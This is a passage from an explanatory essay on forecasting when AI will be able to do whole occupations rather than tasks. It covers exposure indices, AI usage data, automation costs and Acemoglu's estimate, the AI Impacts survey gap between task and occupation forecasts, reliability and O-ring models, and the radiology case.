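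A job can also be highly exposed without any of it being automated. If AI halved the time each of a worker's tasks took, the job would be 100% exposed, but a person would still do all of it, in half the time. Eloundou and colleagues partly address this. When they checked their own ratings, they found that if a task passed the 50% test, the model could usually do the core of it or nearly all of it. Even so, the score doesn't distinguish jobs that AI speeds up from jobs it could take over.

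Another weakness is that most of the raters didn't work in the occupations they were rating, though they knew language models well, since many had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. Eloundou and colleagues also concede that their analysis would be largely invalid if jobs don't break down into tasks. They make no prediction about timing.

### Adding up tasks by working time

Counting tasks is misleading when some take minutes and others fill the day. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to weight each task by its share of working time. O\*NET's surveys show how often workers do a task, but not how long it takes each time. So the researchers had a language model judge which task in each of many pairs takes longer, then solved for durations that fit those judgments and add up to a normal working day.

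For example, under Eloundou and colleagues' weighting, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed, including writing treatment plans and keeping records, but those tasks take up only about 16% of their working time. Across all occupations, weighting tasks by time replaced 11 of the 25 jobs on the list of most exposed occupations and moved the top of the list from clerical work towards analytical work. It lowered the estimated exposure of most jobs but raised it for the most exposed ones.

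Weighting tasks by how much time workers spend on them gives a better estimate of how many hours AI might affect. It doesn't help much in judging whether AI could do the whole job, because a task that takes 2% of the week can be the one that requires a person.

### Why the ratings disagree and go out of date

Epoch AI compared several AI-focused ratings occupation by occupation and found almost no agreement. In the best-matched pair, one rating explained only 8% of the variation in the other. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers used different evidence, such as patents, benchmark results or crowdsourced judgments. Many ratings also don't make clear whether a high score means that AI could do a task or merely help with it, so two researchers could rate a job differently even if they agree about what AI can do.

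The ratings also become outdated, because most researchers judged tasks against the AI of their own time. *GPTs are GPTs* describes text models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so its raters had no reason to consider an agent that can operate a desktop computer for hours. Sam Manning, who co-wrote the study, later listed future AI progress among the things exposure scores don't account for.

In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) tried to build a rating that would last longer. He had language models score the O\*NET tasks on features that should make a task easy or hard for any AI. One is how much people differ in ability. People differ widely at mathematics but much less at picking things up, which evolution had far longer to refine. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for AI. The other features are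 how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how efficient the brain is at the task compared with an artificial neural network.

Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Schaal takes this as support for having AI rate tasks, but the support is weakened because language models read the same O\*NET descriptions in both cases and could have made the same errors. If Schaal is right about the features, his index gives a likely order in which tasks will become automatable, but no dates.

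### What people already use AI for

Some researchers use records of how people actually use AI instead of raters' guesses about what it can do. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published an Economic Index that matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. Outsiders can't check it because the conversations are private, so Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, did the same matching with a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

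The researchers started with about 1.7 million unique conversations in English. A language model classified 47% of them as related to work and summarized each of those as a single request. A search program then found the three O\*NET tasks closest in meaning to each request, and a second model removed any task that didn't involve the same core skill.

They measured how deeply AI had entered each job by the share of its tasks that appeared in a minimum number of conversations. Only 0.4% of occupations had AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found about 4%. The tenfold gap shows how much the result depends on whose conversations are studied and where the minimum is set. The public collection also includes conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5.

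Exposure ratings seem to predict use. Schaal cites a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in which Eloundou and colleagues' scores had a correlation above 0.7 with actual use. However, use is a poor guide to what AI can do. People may ask for help with a task because AI does it well, or because they are experimenting and will redo the work themselves. They may also avoid AI for work it could do. Law had the lowest use of any white-collar field in both indexes, but confidentiality might explain that just as well as AI's lack of skill.

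Somerstep and colleagues therefore tested ability separately by running one model, Kimi K2.5, through almost 5,000 simulated work scenarios in nine occupations. It usually followed the right overall steps but made only about 60% of the required software calls correctly. The same model had written the scenarios and simulated the software, so the results are weak evidence about performance in real workplaces.

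Experiments with workers are more convincing. In one that Manning describes, people using AI finished professional writing tasks in 40% less time and with 18% better quality. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 made management consultants 25% faster at developing product ideas, but lowered their rate of correct answers by 19% on a business problem chosen to be difficult for AI. Such experiments measure how much AI helped people with a few tasks when the study was run, so, like data on AI use, they only cover the past.

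### When is automation worth paying for?

AI might be able to do a task but still cost more than the worker. Svanberg and colleagues studied this in 2024 for computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. Erdil (2025) reports in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that they found only 23% of the work exposed to computer vision would have been cheaper to automate than to leave to people.

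One reason automation may not pay is that a firm has too few employees doing the work. Suppose a vision system costs $24,000 a year, including a share of what it cost to build, and can do a tenth of the work of each employee, who costs $50,000 a year. It saves $5,000 a year per employee. A firm with one such employee would lose $19,000 a year by buying the system, and a firm with ten would gain $26,000.

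This approach can produce a date, which exposure scoring can't. If the system's cost falls by 20% a year, it drops below $5,000 after just over seven years, and the small firm should then buy it too. But the approach only works for tasks that AI can already do at some price, because other tasks have no current cost to project forward.

A figure for computer vision may not apply to language models either. Someone who wants a camera system to inspect one product may have to pay for equipment and training data that are useful for little else. The developer of a general language model can spread the model's cost over millions of users and thousands of tasks, so more of the exposed work might be worth automating.

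### Acemoglu's small number

The economist Daron Acemoglu combined exposure and cost in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate how much AI would raise productivity over ten years. In rounded figures, which follow Erdil's account, the calculation goes like this:

1. About 20% of US work, measured by wages, is exposed to language models. This comes from Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Only 23% of that is worth automating, going by the computer vision study. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of work.
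3. On that work, AI saves about 30% of labor costs.
4. Labor is about half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by about 15%.
5. The overall gain is 4.6% × 15%, or about 0.7%.

Erdil gets 0.8% in the last step because he converts the 15% cost reduction into a 17.6% productivity gain (1/0.85 − 1) before multiplying. The result is small either way because it is a product of several fractions, and it changes in proportion to each. If all the exposed work were worth automating, the 15% figure would give a gain of 3%. If half of all work were also exposed, the gain would be 7.5%.

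Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepts the arithmetic as a fair estimate for a technology he calls "LLMs, but better". But he objects that the estimate relies on a list of what AI could do in 2023 and holds that list nearly fixed for a decade. He points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. An estimate of AI's effects based on that table would have left out most of what people used AI for by 2025.

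He accuses Frey and Osborne of a similar mistake, quoting a passage in which they limit computers to problems that a programmer can specify. That is not quite fair, because they also argued that computers could take over almost any non-routine task once there was enough data, except where the bottlenecks they listed applied. They wrongly expected creative work to be hard to automate for decades, which is still an error about future abilities.

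For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain, which shows that the tasks are possible. He thinks developers already have roughly the brain's computing power and a lifetime's worth of training data for most tasks, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 calculations, while AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. Suppose the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between those levels on a logarithmic scale. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would then cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, giving a 16 to 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by that year. Erdil starts from 20% and halves it for uncertainty about the forecasting model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse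 algorithm with more computing power.

The date in this forecast comes almost entirely from the assumption of equal likelihood, for which there is little evidence. The forecast also covers human-level AI in general and gives no separate dates for jobs such as accounting or nursing.

The best defense of Acemoglu is that his estimate covers only ten years of productivity gains, and employers take time to reorganize work. An ability that appears in the eighth year may add little by the tenth, so most of the gain has to come from work that AI can already do or will soon be able to do. The exposure ratings he used also partly accounted for software that nobody had built yet. Every step of his calculation is visible, so anyone who expects AI to improve faster can change the 20% or the 23% and recalculate. Erdil concedes that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI already does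 passably.

This defense works for a forecast of productivity if adoption really is slow, but not for a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Somerstep and colleagues note that in 2025 agents could complete less than 3% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. In November 2026 the record was 41.3%. A 2023 list of automatable tasks was badly out of date within a few years, as Erdil had predicted.

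### Testing AI on one writer's job

Another way to avoid relying on old ratings is to give current AI real work and judge the results. Anson Ho based his dates for three of his own tasks on a trial of this kind at Epoch AI in February 2026. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task and counted it as done only if he would use the result.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
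|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong numbers and missing features | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many errors that he would rather start again | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article onto two publishing platforms | Main text copied to one platform, footnotes invented | 10% | mid-2028 |

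The website task was the easiest to forecast a date for, because it resembles the software tasks that METR uses. The best models then had a 50% time horizon of about six hours, and Ho expected that to double twice a year, reaching about a day by December. He guessed that the task would take a person who knew the model several days. His forecast may have been too cautious, because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that same month, was already about 12 hours.

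Moving the article takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious clicking. One AI agent couldn't copy and paste the text. Another hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho cites a finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. That would reduce a five-hour horizon to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. At two doublings a year, the horizon would reach two hours in another 2 to 2.7 years, between early and late 2028. Ho's estimate of mid-2028 falls within that range.

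He found no trend to extrapolate for the article, so he relied on judgment. AI writing had improved a lot, but he expected companies to put more effort into programming, which pays better and is easier to score. He therefore gave the article the latest date, even though he finds writing it easier than building the website.

Someone more skilled at using AI might have got better results. But unlike an exposure score, each of Ho's forecasts has a clear test and a date, so it can be proved wrong. The first can be checked at the end of 2026. No model met the standard for an employee in Hong's later trial at the same institute, which fits the low probabilities Ho gave for this year.

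The trial still doesn't show when AI could do the whole job. Ho gives the example of his colleagues' podcast, which the staff prepare for mostly by writing questions. If AI wrote better questions than they do, the difficult part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording, and nobody has tested AI on that. He suggests that lawyers, economists and others repeat the exercise with three tasks of their own. Their results would still be estimates of when AI could do individual tasks, whereas surveys collect experts' estimates for whole occupations.

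## Why do AI researchers expect AI to do every task decades before every occupation?

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has come closest to a controlled comparison of forecasts about tasks and occupations. It has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016, asking some about all tasks and others about all occupations. In every round, the first group expected AI to be able to do all tasks more than half a century before the second group expected it to be able to do all occupations.

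*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) gives the wording for the 2023 survey round, which had 2,778 respondents. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for each one "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both questions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

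AI Impacts randomly divided the respondents, with 1,714 answering the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question. The table shows the year in which each group's combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

| Survey year | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
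| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the waits of 45 and 122 years in the first row. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the last row come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

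The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has nearly halved in years since 2022, but the expected waits for both have also shortened. The wait for FAOL is as long as it has ever been relative to the wait for HLMI.

These answers are odd because HLMI seems to guarantee FAOL. If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The FAOL question even refers to an occupation as a task, in the phrase "could be built to carry out the task".

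The two dates come from different people, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, and the gap has appeared in four separate surveys, so it is very unlikely that the two groups simply held different views about AI. Something about the questions must be causing the gap.

### What could cause the gap?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the forecasts differ. They describe the gap as a framing effect insofar as the two questions refer to the same event, but the questions differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this which part of the framing matters.

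Respondents asked about occupations may have thought about when employers would replace workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues thought this possible after testing the questions. However, a fixed delay for adoption would separate the two forecasts by the same number of years at every probability. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts were only ten years apart at 10% probability (2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations), but 69 years apart at 50%. The 2016 respondents also gave early dates for some occupations, including 2027 for truck drivers and 2031 for retail salespeople. If they were thinking of adoption, they must have expected it to be quick in some occupations and extremely slow in others.

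Another possibility is that respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The best evidence against this comes from the 2016 survey, which also asked respondents when AI would be able to do specific occupations. Grace and colleagues broke down the answers by where respondents had studied as undergraduates.

| Years from 2016 to a 50% chance | Asia | North America |
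|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 30 | 74 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 104 | 169 |

Surgery takes very skilled hands, yet both groups expected machines to manage it long before AI research, which people mostly do at a computer. Respondents educated in Asia put the automation of AI researchers 79 years after the automation of every task, and "every task" includes all the tasks of AI researchers. So the gap can appear for a single desk job. (They also put AI researchers five years after all occupations, which is impossible. The numbers for each region are probably quite noisy.)

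The 2023 answers also suggest that most respondents don't forget about physical tasks when they date HLMI. When respondents named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, 91 answers were in computing and mathematics, the largest group, followed by 77 in the sciences. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to wire a new home within 17 years, sooner than HLMI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh put nearly the same HLMI question to other experts in 2017, and robotics researchers gave a median of 2065, compared with 2061 for AI experts. If most people forgot about physical tasks, we'd expect the roboticists' date to be much later than the others'.

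AI researchers may overestimate how hard their own job is to automate, which would weaken the evidence from both surveys. Even so, physical work is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### Does thinking about a hard job move the date?

The two groups also did different things before they gave their dates. In 2023 the FAOL group first estimated when machines would be able to do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, and finally gave a date for the automation of all occupations.

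Naming a very hard occupation just before forecasting might matter a lot, because the date for "all" occupations depends on the hardest one. Suppose there are 20 occupations, each with an independent 90% chance of being automatable by 2060. The chance that all 20 are automatable by then is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Someone who has just named a very hard occupation is more likely to account for this than someone thinking of typical jobs.

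The same reasoning applies to tasks, and there are far more tasks than occupations, so a careful forecaster should expect "every task" to take at least as long as "every occupation". The HLMI group probably didn't go through the hard cases, and other answers in the survey suggest that people's dates for HLMI are only weakly related to their dates for particular tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the one for FAOL moved 48 years earlier.

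The 2023 respondents also gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years, but a 50% chance of HLMI within 24. This suggests that some respondents gave an HLMI date without asking which task would come last. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because human workers hardly ever solve such problems and AI Impacts defined feasibility differently for the specific tasks.

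Of the possible causes, this one seems to fit the evidence best. It could also explain the late dates forecast for automating AI researchers' own job, because a respondent considering one familiar job will easily think of parts that are hard to automate. But it doesn't show which date is better. Thinking of a hard occupation might correct an oversight, or it might make people focus on an extreme case and be too pessimistic about all the others.

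The HLMI question also includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question does not. People in the FAOL group could therefore have allowed for a war or some other disaster that holds back research, but they would have to think it very likely for this to explain the whole gap. The 2023 FAOL forecast reached 10% in 2037, when the HLMI forecast was between 10% and 50%. If the HLMI forecast was about 30%, disruption would have to prevent automation in two out of three cases where it would otherwise have happened by 2037. Few AI researchers are likely to be that pessimistic about science between 2023 and 2037, so the assumption probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

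Finally, both dates could be reasonable if an occupation is more than its tasks. The payroll clerk, for example, also has to answer for a wrong decision. A respondent might expect machines to do every task by 2047 and still doubt that they could do a whole job until years later. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. In 2023, respondents expected AI to have a 50% chance of being able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years. The 2016 respondents had put the whole job of an AI researcher at least 80 years away. The FAOL date moved only 22 years earlier in the seven years between those answers, so a similar change for AI researchers wouldn't close the gap.

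However, this explanation depends on a narrow reading of "task". If running a payroll department for a year counts as a task, HLMI includes it. The survey left respondents to decide how large a task could be, and we can't tell from the dates they gave what they decided.

AI Impacts could distinguish between several of these explanations by randomizing more of its survey. It could let half of the FAOL group skip the questions about specific occupations, and include the assumption about scientific progress for half of each group. It could also ask some people both questions, one after the other, to see whether they still give dates decades apart once they notice the conflict.

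### Asking for a year or for a probability

A second framing effect appears within each question. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked in what year the chance would reach each one. It gave the other half three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability by each date. Someone with a settled view would give the same forecast either way.

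The respondents' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, those asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it at 2057. The same pattern had appeared in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the published date of 2047.

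This effect doesn't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because AI Impacts used both forms of each question. It does show that people hold these forecasts loosely. The HLMI date moved five years earlier between 2023 and 2024, but changing the form of the question had moved it more than three times as far. The shift between 2022 and 2023 was still real, since even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

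### How averaging changes the date

Nobody in the surveys has to have said 2047 or 2116. Each person gave three points, and AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to them (the cumulative form of a gamma distribution), which gives that person's probability for every year. It then averaged the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i* gives to the event happening by year *t*, the combined forecast for *n* people is

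*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*))

and the published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

Using the median instead of the mean can change the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of full automation by 2100 at 90%, 60% and 0%. The mean is 50%, so the published date is 2100, but the median is 60% and would have reached 50% earlier. If the answers were 90%, 30% and 30%, the mean would still be 50%, but the median would be 30%, giving a later date. The choice matters most when people disagree strongly, as they do here.

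The fitted curves are a particular problem for FAOL. In 2023 its 50% date was 2116, 93 years away, but the half of the group who received fixed dates usually gave no probability for anything more than 50 years ahead. Their probabilities for 2116 therefore come from extending each person's curve more than four decades past the last answer, and a different type of curve could have given a noticeably different date. This is less of a problem for HLMI because its 50% date was 24 years away, within the range people were considering.

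A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, uses medians and combines the HLMI and FAOL answers into one estimate. It argues that publishing two results without a headline figure left room for selective interpretation, and finds that the HLMI dates have been reported far more widely than the FAOL dates. People who follow the subject through the news have therefore probably seen only the earlier date. Combining the answers makes sense if both questions are about the same event. But if occupations are harder to automate than tasks, the combined date mixes forecasts of two different events and doesn't predict either one.

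The sample also affects the dates. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey, received 2,052 replies, and analyzed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. If they expect faster progress than academics do, both dates are too late. That wouldn't explain the gap between them, since the same kind of people answered both questions.

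### A panel that defines AGI by occupations

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. In the survey round from 20 April to 11 May 2026, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

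The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Yet the experts' date for AGI is only eight years after the latest HLMI date and 48 years before the latest FAOL date, so asking about occupations doesn't by itself push forecasts into the next century.

The gap is much smaller in the panel's forecasts, but that may not be because they left out physical occupations. The dates for AI researchers count against that explanation, and the panel differed in other ways. It consisted of different people, who answered more than a year later, after AI had improved a great deal. They were also predicting when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which is partly a forecast of other people's opinions.

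The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so without that assumption, the year when the chance reaches 50% must be somewhat later than 2050. That later year is the fairer one to compare with the AI Impacts dates.

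## Why can AI do most of a job's tasks and still not do the job?

There are good reasons why AI might be able to do most of a job's tasks well before it can do the job, and some of them are simple arithmetic. The survey respondents who forecast that AI would be able to do occupations decades later than tasks may still have been inconsistent.

### Errors over a long chain

Suppose a job has 20 steps, a failure at any step spoils the result, and AI gets each step right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, so that failing one step doesn't change the chance of failing another, AI will complete the whole job only 36% of the time (0.95^20). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete the job 82% of the time. To complete the job 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time.

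Real errors often aren't independent. An AI might misunderstand one client in 20 and get every step wrong for that client, but get every step right for the others. It would then get 95% of steps right and also complete the whole job for 95% of clients. When errors tend to cluster, the chance of getting all 20 steps right is between 36% and 95%.

Someone may also catch the errors. If a check finds and fixes four out of five errors, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of finishing rises from 36% to 82%. In payroll, for example, the total in the bank file has to match the total on the payslips, so a mismatch is easy to spot. But the totals will still match if the AI relies on the wrong person's account of who worked on Saturday.

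A firm can also have AI do many steps and a person check only the end result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer et al., 2026) analyzes this arrangement with the example of a data scientist who fetches data, analyzes it and drafts a report. Checking the report takes the same effort whether AI did only the drafting or the analysis as well, so the only drawback of handing over the analysis is a lower chance of success. If the final check is reliable and the attempts are independent, even a 36% success rate might be good enough, because the firm would need 2.8 attempts on average. It wouldn't be good enough if each check took a person half a day, or if the AI had already paid the wrong people before the check.

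The METR time horizon relevant to a job also depends on how reliably the job must be done. Epoch AI gives an example from early 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success. At 80% it was about 15 minutes, and at 99% it would have been under a minute if METR's curve held that far, though METR has too little data to estimate such high success rates properly. METR's human testers completed only about half of the hour-long tasks themselves, though some gave up out of boredom or moved on to tasks that paid better. The right standard for automating a job is therefore the reliability of the worker who does it now, which may be well below 99%.

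### Five times the output, and still a worker

Now suppose that AI never makes mistakes but can do only part of the job. If it takes over a share *s* of the working time at no cost, a worker can spend all their time on the rest, and their output can rise at most by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*)

The limit is fivefold at 80% automation, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. Time spent checking the AI's work lowers the limit. If checking takes a tenth of the time the automated work used to take, a worker at 80% automation still needs 28% of the original hours, and the limit falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

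However large the factor gets, somebody still has to do the remaining work until *s* reaches 100%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in May 2026, suggesting that if AI did 90% of a job, people would all move to the other 10%. Gans replies that there might instead be less work and fewer people doing it. The formula is consistent with both outcomes because it limits each worker's output but doesn't determine how many workers a firm wants.

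### When every task has to go well

The calculation above treats tasks as separate blocks of time, but in many jobs the quality of one task affects the value of the others. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 by multiplying the qualities of all the tasks together, so that one task done very badly ruins the product. He called it the O-ring model, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor applied this idea to automation, arguing that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

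Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, added the worker's limited time to the model. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the details. A worker divides *h* hours evenly among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, *a*. Machines then take over *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, and the worker divides the same hours among the rest. Output changes from (*ah*/*n*)^*n* to

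*θ*^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

If the quality of each of the payroll clerk's five tasks starts at 1, output is also 1. When a machine takes over one task and does it equally well, the clerk has 25% more time for each of the other four, and output rises to 1.25^4, or 2.44. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus effect. Because of it, the first machine could do its task much worse than the clerk did without reducing output. But the clerk also gets better at the remaining tasks, so a machine has to compete with higher quality to take over any of those.

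| Task being automated | Machine quality needed to avoid lowering output (clerk's original quality = 100%) |
|---|---|
| First | 41% |
| Second | 53% |
| Third | 74% |
| Fourth | 125% |
| Fifth | 500% |

In the model's formula, a clerk who spends five times as long on discrepancies settles them five times as well, which is unrealistic. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the range in the table narrows to between 64% and 224%. The table also leaves out cost, which matters most for the fifth task, because automating it saves the clerk's entire wage. Imas emphasizes this incentive. A firm might refuse to spend $10 million to automate one task out of twenty, but be willing to spend it if that task is the only one left.

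The model also explains why firms may automate several tasks at once rather than one at a time. If the machines match the clerk's original quality, the first adds 1.44 to output and the second adds 2.19. If each machine costs the equivalent of 1.6 units of output, a firm loses money by buying one but profits by buying two. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up the tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on each other.

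### Bottlenecks that nobody listed

All of this assumes that we know what the tasks are, but a list of tasks rarely includes the context that a person supplies without noticing. AI could write a decent email years ago, much faster than a person. But when an Epoch AI researcher looked through emails he had received, he found that answering them took more than writing. To reply to one about a possible job, the AI would need to know his schedule and whether he was interested. To reply to another, it would need to know what he and the sender had said in an earlier conversation.

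It is hard to guess which of a job's tasks AI can't do, because tasks that are easy for people are often hard for AI, and vice versa. This is known as Moravec's paradox. A computer program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, but ten years later Anson Ho's AI agents struggled to copy an article from one website to another. People tend to assume the hard part of a job is whatever they find hard themselves, but AI may learn that part first.

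People can't fully describe much of what they know how to do, which economists call Polanyi's paradox. This knowledge is scarce in both written training data and job descriptions, so the people rating a job may overlook the same things that AI lacks. In Schaal's ratings, better-paid jobs rely more on this kind of knowledge.

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, says bottlenecks are often hard to see until you run into them. He warns that forecasters who decide a job "is just doing Y" and then predict when AI can do Y will usually pick a date that is too early. The best-known example is a forecast about radiologists.

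### What happened to radiologists?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, he thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. He added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

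AI tools for radiology arrived quickly. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, and that it is free and runs on an ordinary graphics card. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *This job has become the ultimate case study* that by February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, 1,041 of them for radiology. The radiology devices flag urgent scans, mark possible tumors, measure organs, sharpen images and help to draft reports.

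Radiologists look for many things besides pneumonia, and looking at scans is only part of their work. They also compare what they find with the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to other doctors and sign the report. Some examine patients. Software built to do one task alone may not fit into this work. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes radiologists working with a system called CheXpert. When they disagreed with it, they could only accept its statistical best guess or ignore it, because they couldn't discuss the case with it.

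Ten years after Hinton's forecast, radiologists are in short supply. The American College of Radiology has called the shortage a crisis, and some hospitals and imaging centers have had backlogs of more than a month. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the average salary was $571,000 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

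Commentators sometimes also cite the shortage of radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the shortage at about 600 in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has about 2,920 technologists. But theirs is a different occupation from the radiologist's, with much more physical work, so the shortage is weak evidence about Hinton's forecast.

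Hinton has since said he meant one task, not the whole profession, according to *توقّعوا نهايتهم فارتفعت رواتبهم..مهنة تهزم نبوءات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. If so, he may have been roughly right about the task. But his advice to stop training people only made sense if AI would take over the rest of the job too.

Demand for scans has also grown, as it did when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, describes a study at Vancouver General Hospital, where radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year of the change. No radiologists were laid off. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners also became faster in those years, so digital images weren't the only cause. An aging population explains some of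 today's demand, and AI's contribution is unclear.

Legal and financial barriers also help protect radiologists from being replaced. Ben West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, took a random sample of ten AI radiology products and found that patients couldn't legally use any of them without a professional. Only one had its own billing code, which providers could use only in combination with human work. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with AI could also expect malpractice suits, and some insurers refuse to cover suits over mistakes made by AI. West concludes that we can't infer much from radiology about jobs without such protections.

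His objection is a good one. Radiology shows that forecasters can't predict employment directly from AI's performance on one task, but it doesn't show whether AI could do the whole job if the law allowed it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Willison (2025), said he knew of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI. He suspects that jobs are more than bundles of tasks, and that we believe otherwise mainly about jobs we don't understand well. Alternatively, researchers may have tested AI only on the tasks that are easiest to define. Either way, we can't tell from radiology how much of the delay comes from AI's limits.

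### Could the last tasks fall together?

The arguments so far might suggest that the last few tasks will take a long time. Only some of them support that.

Small gains in reliability at each step can also cause a sudden change in whether AI can do the whole job. In a job of 100 independent steps, AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job less than 1% of the time. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Someone who tested AI only on the whole job would see it fail almost every time, then succeed most of the time perhaps a few model generations later.

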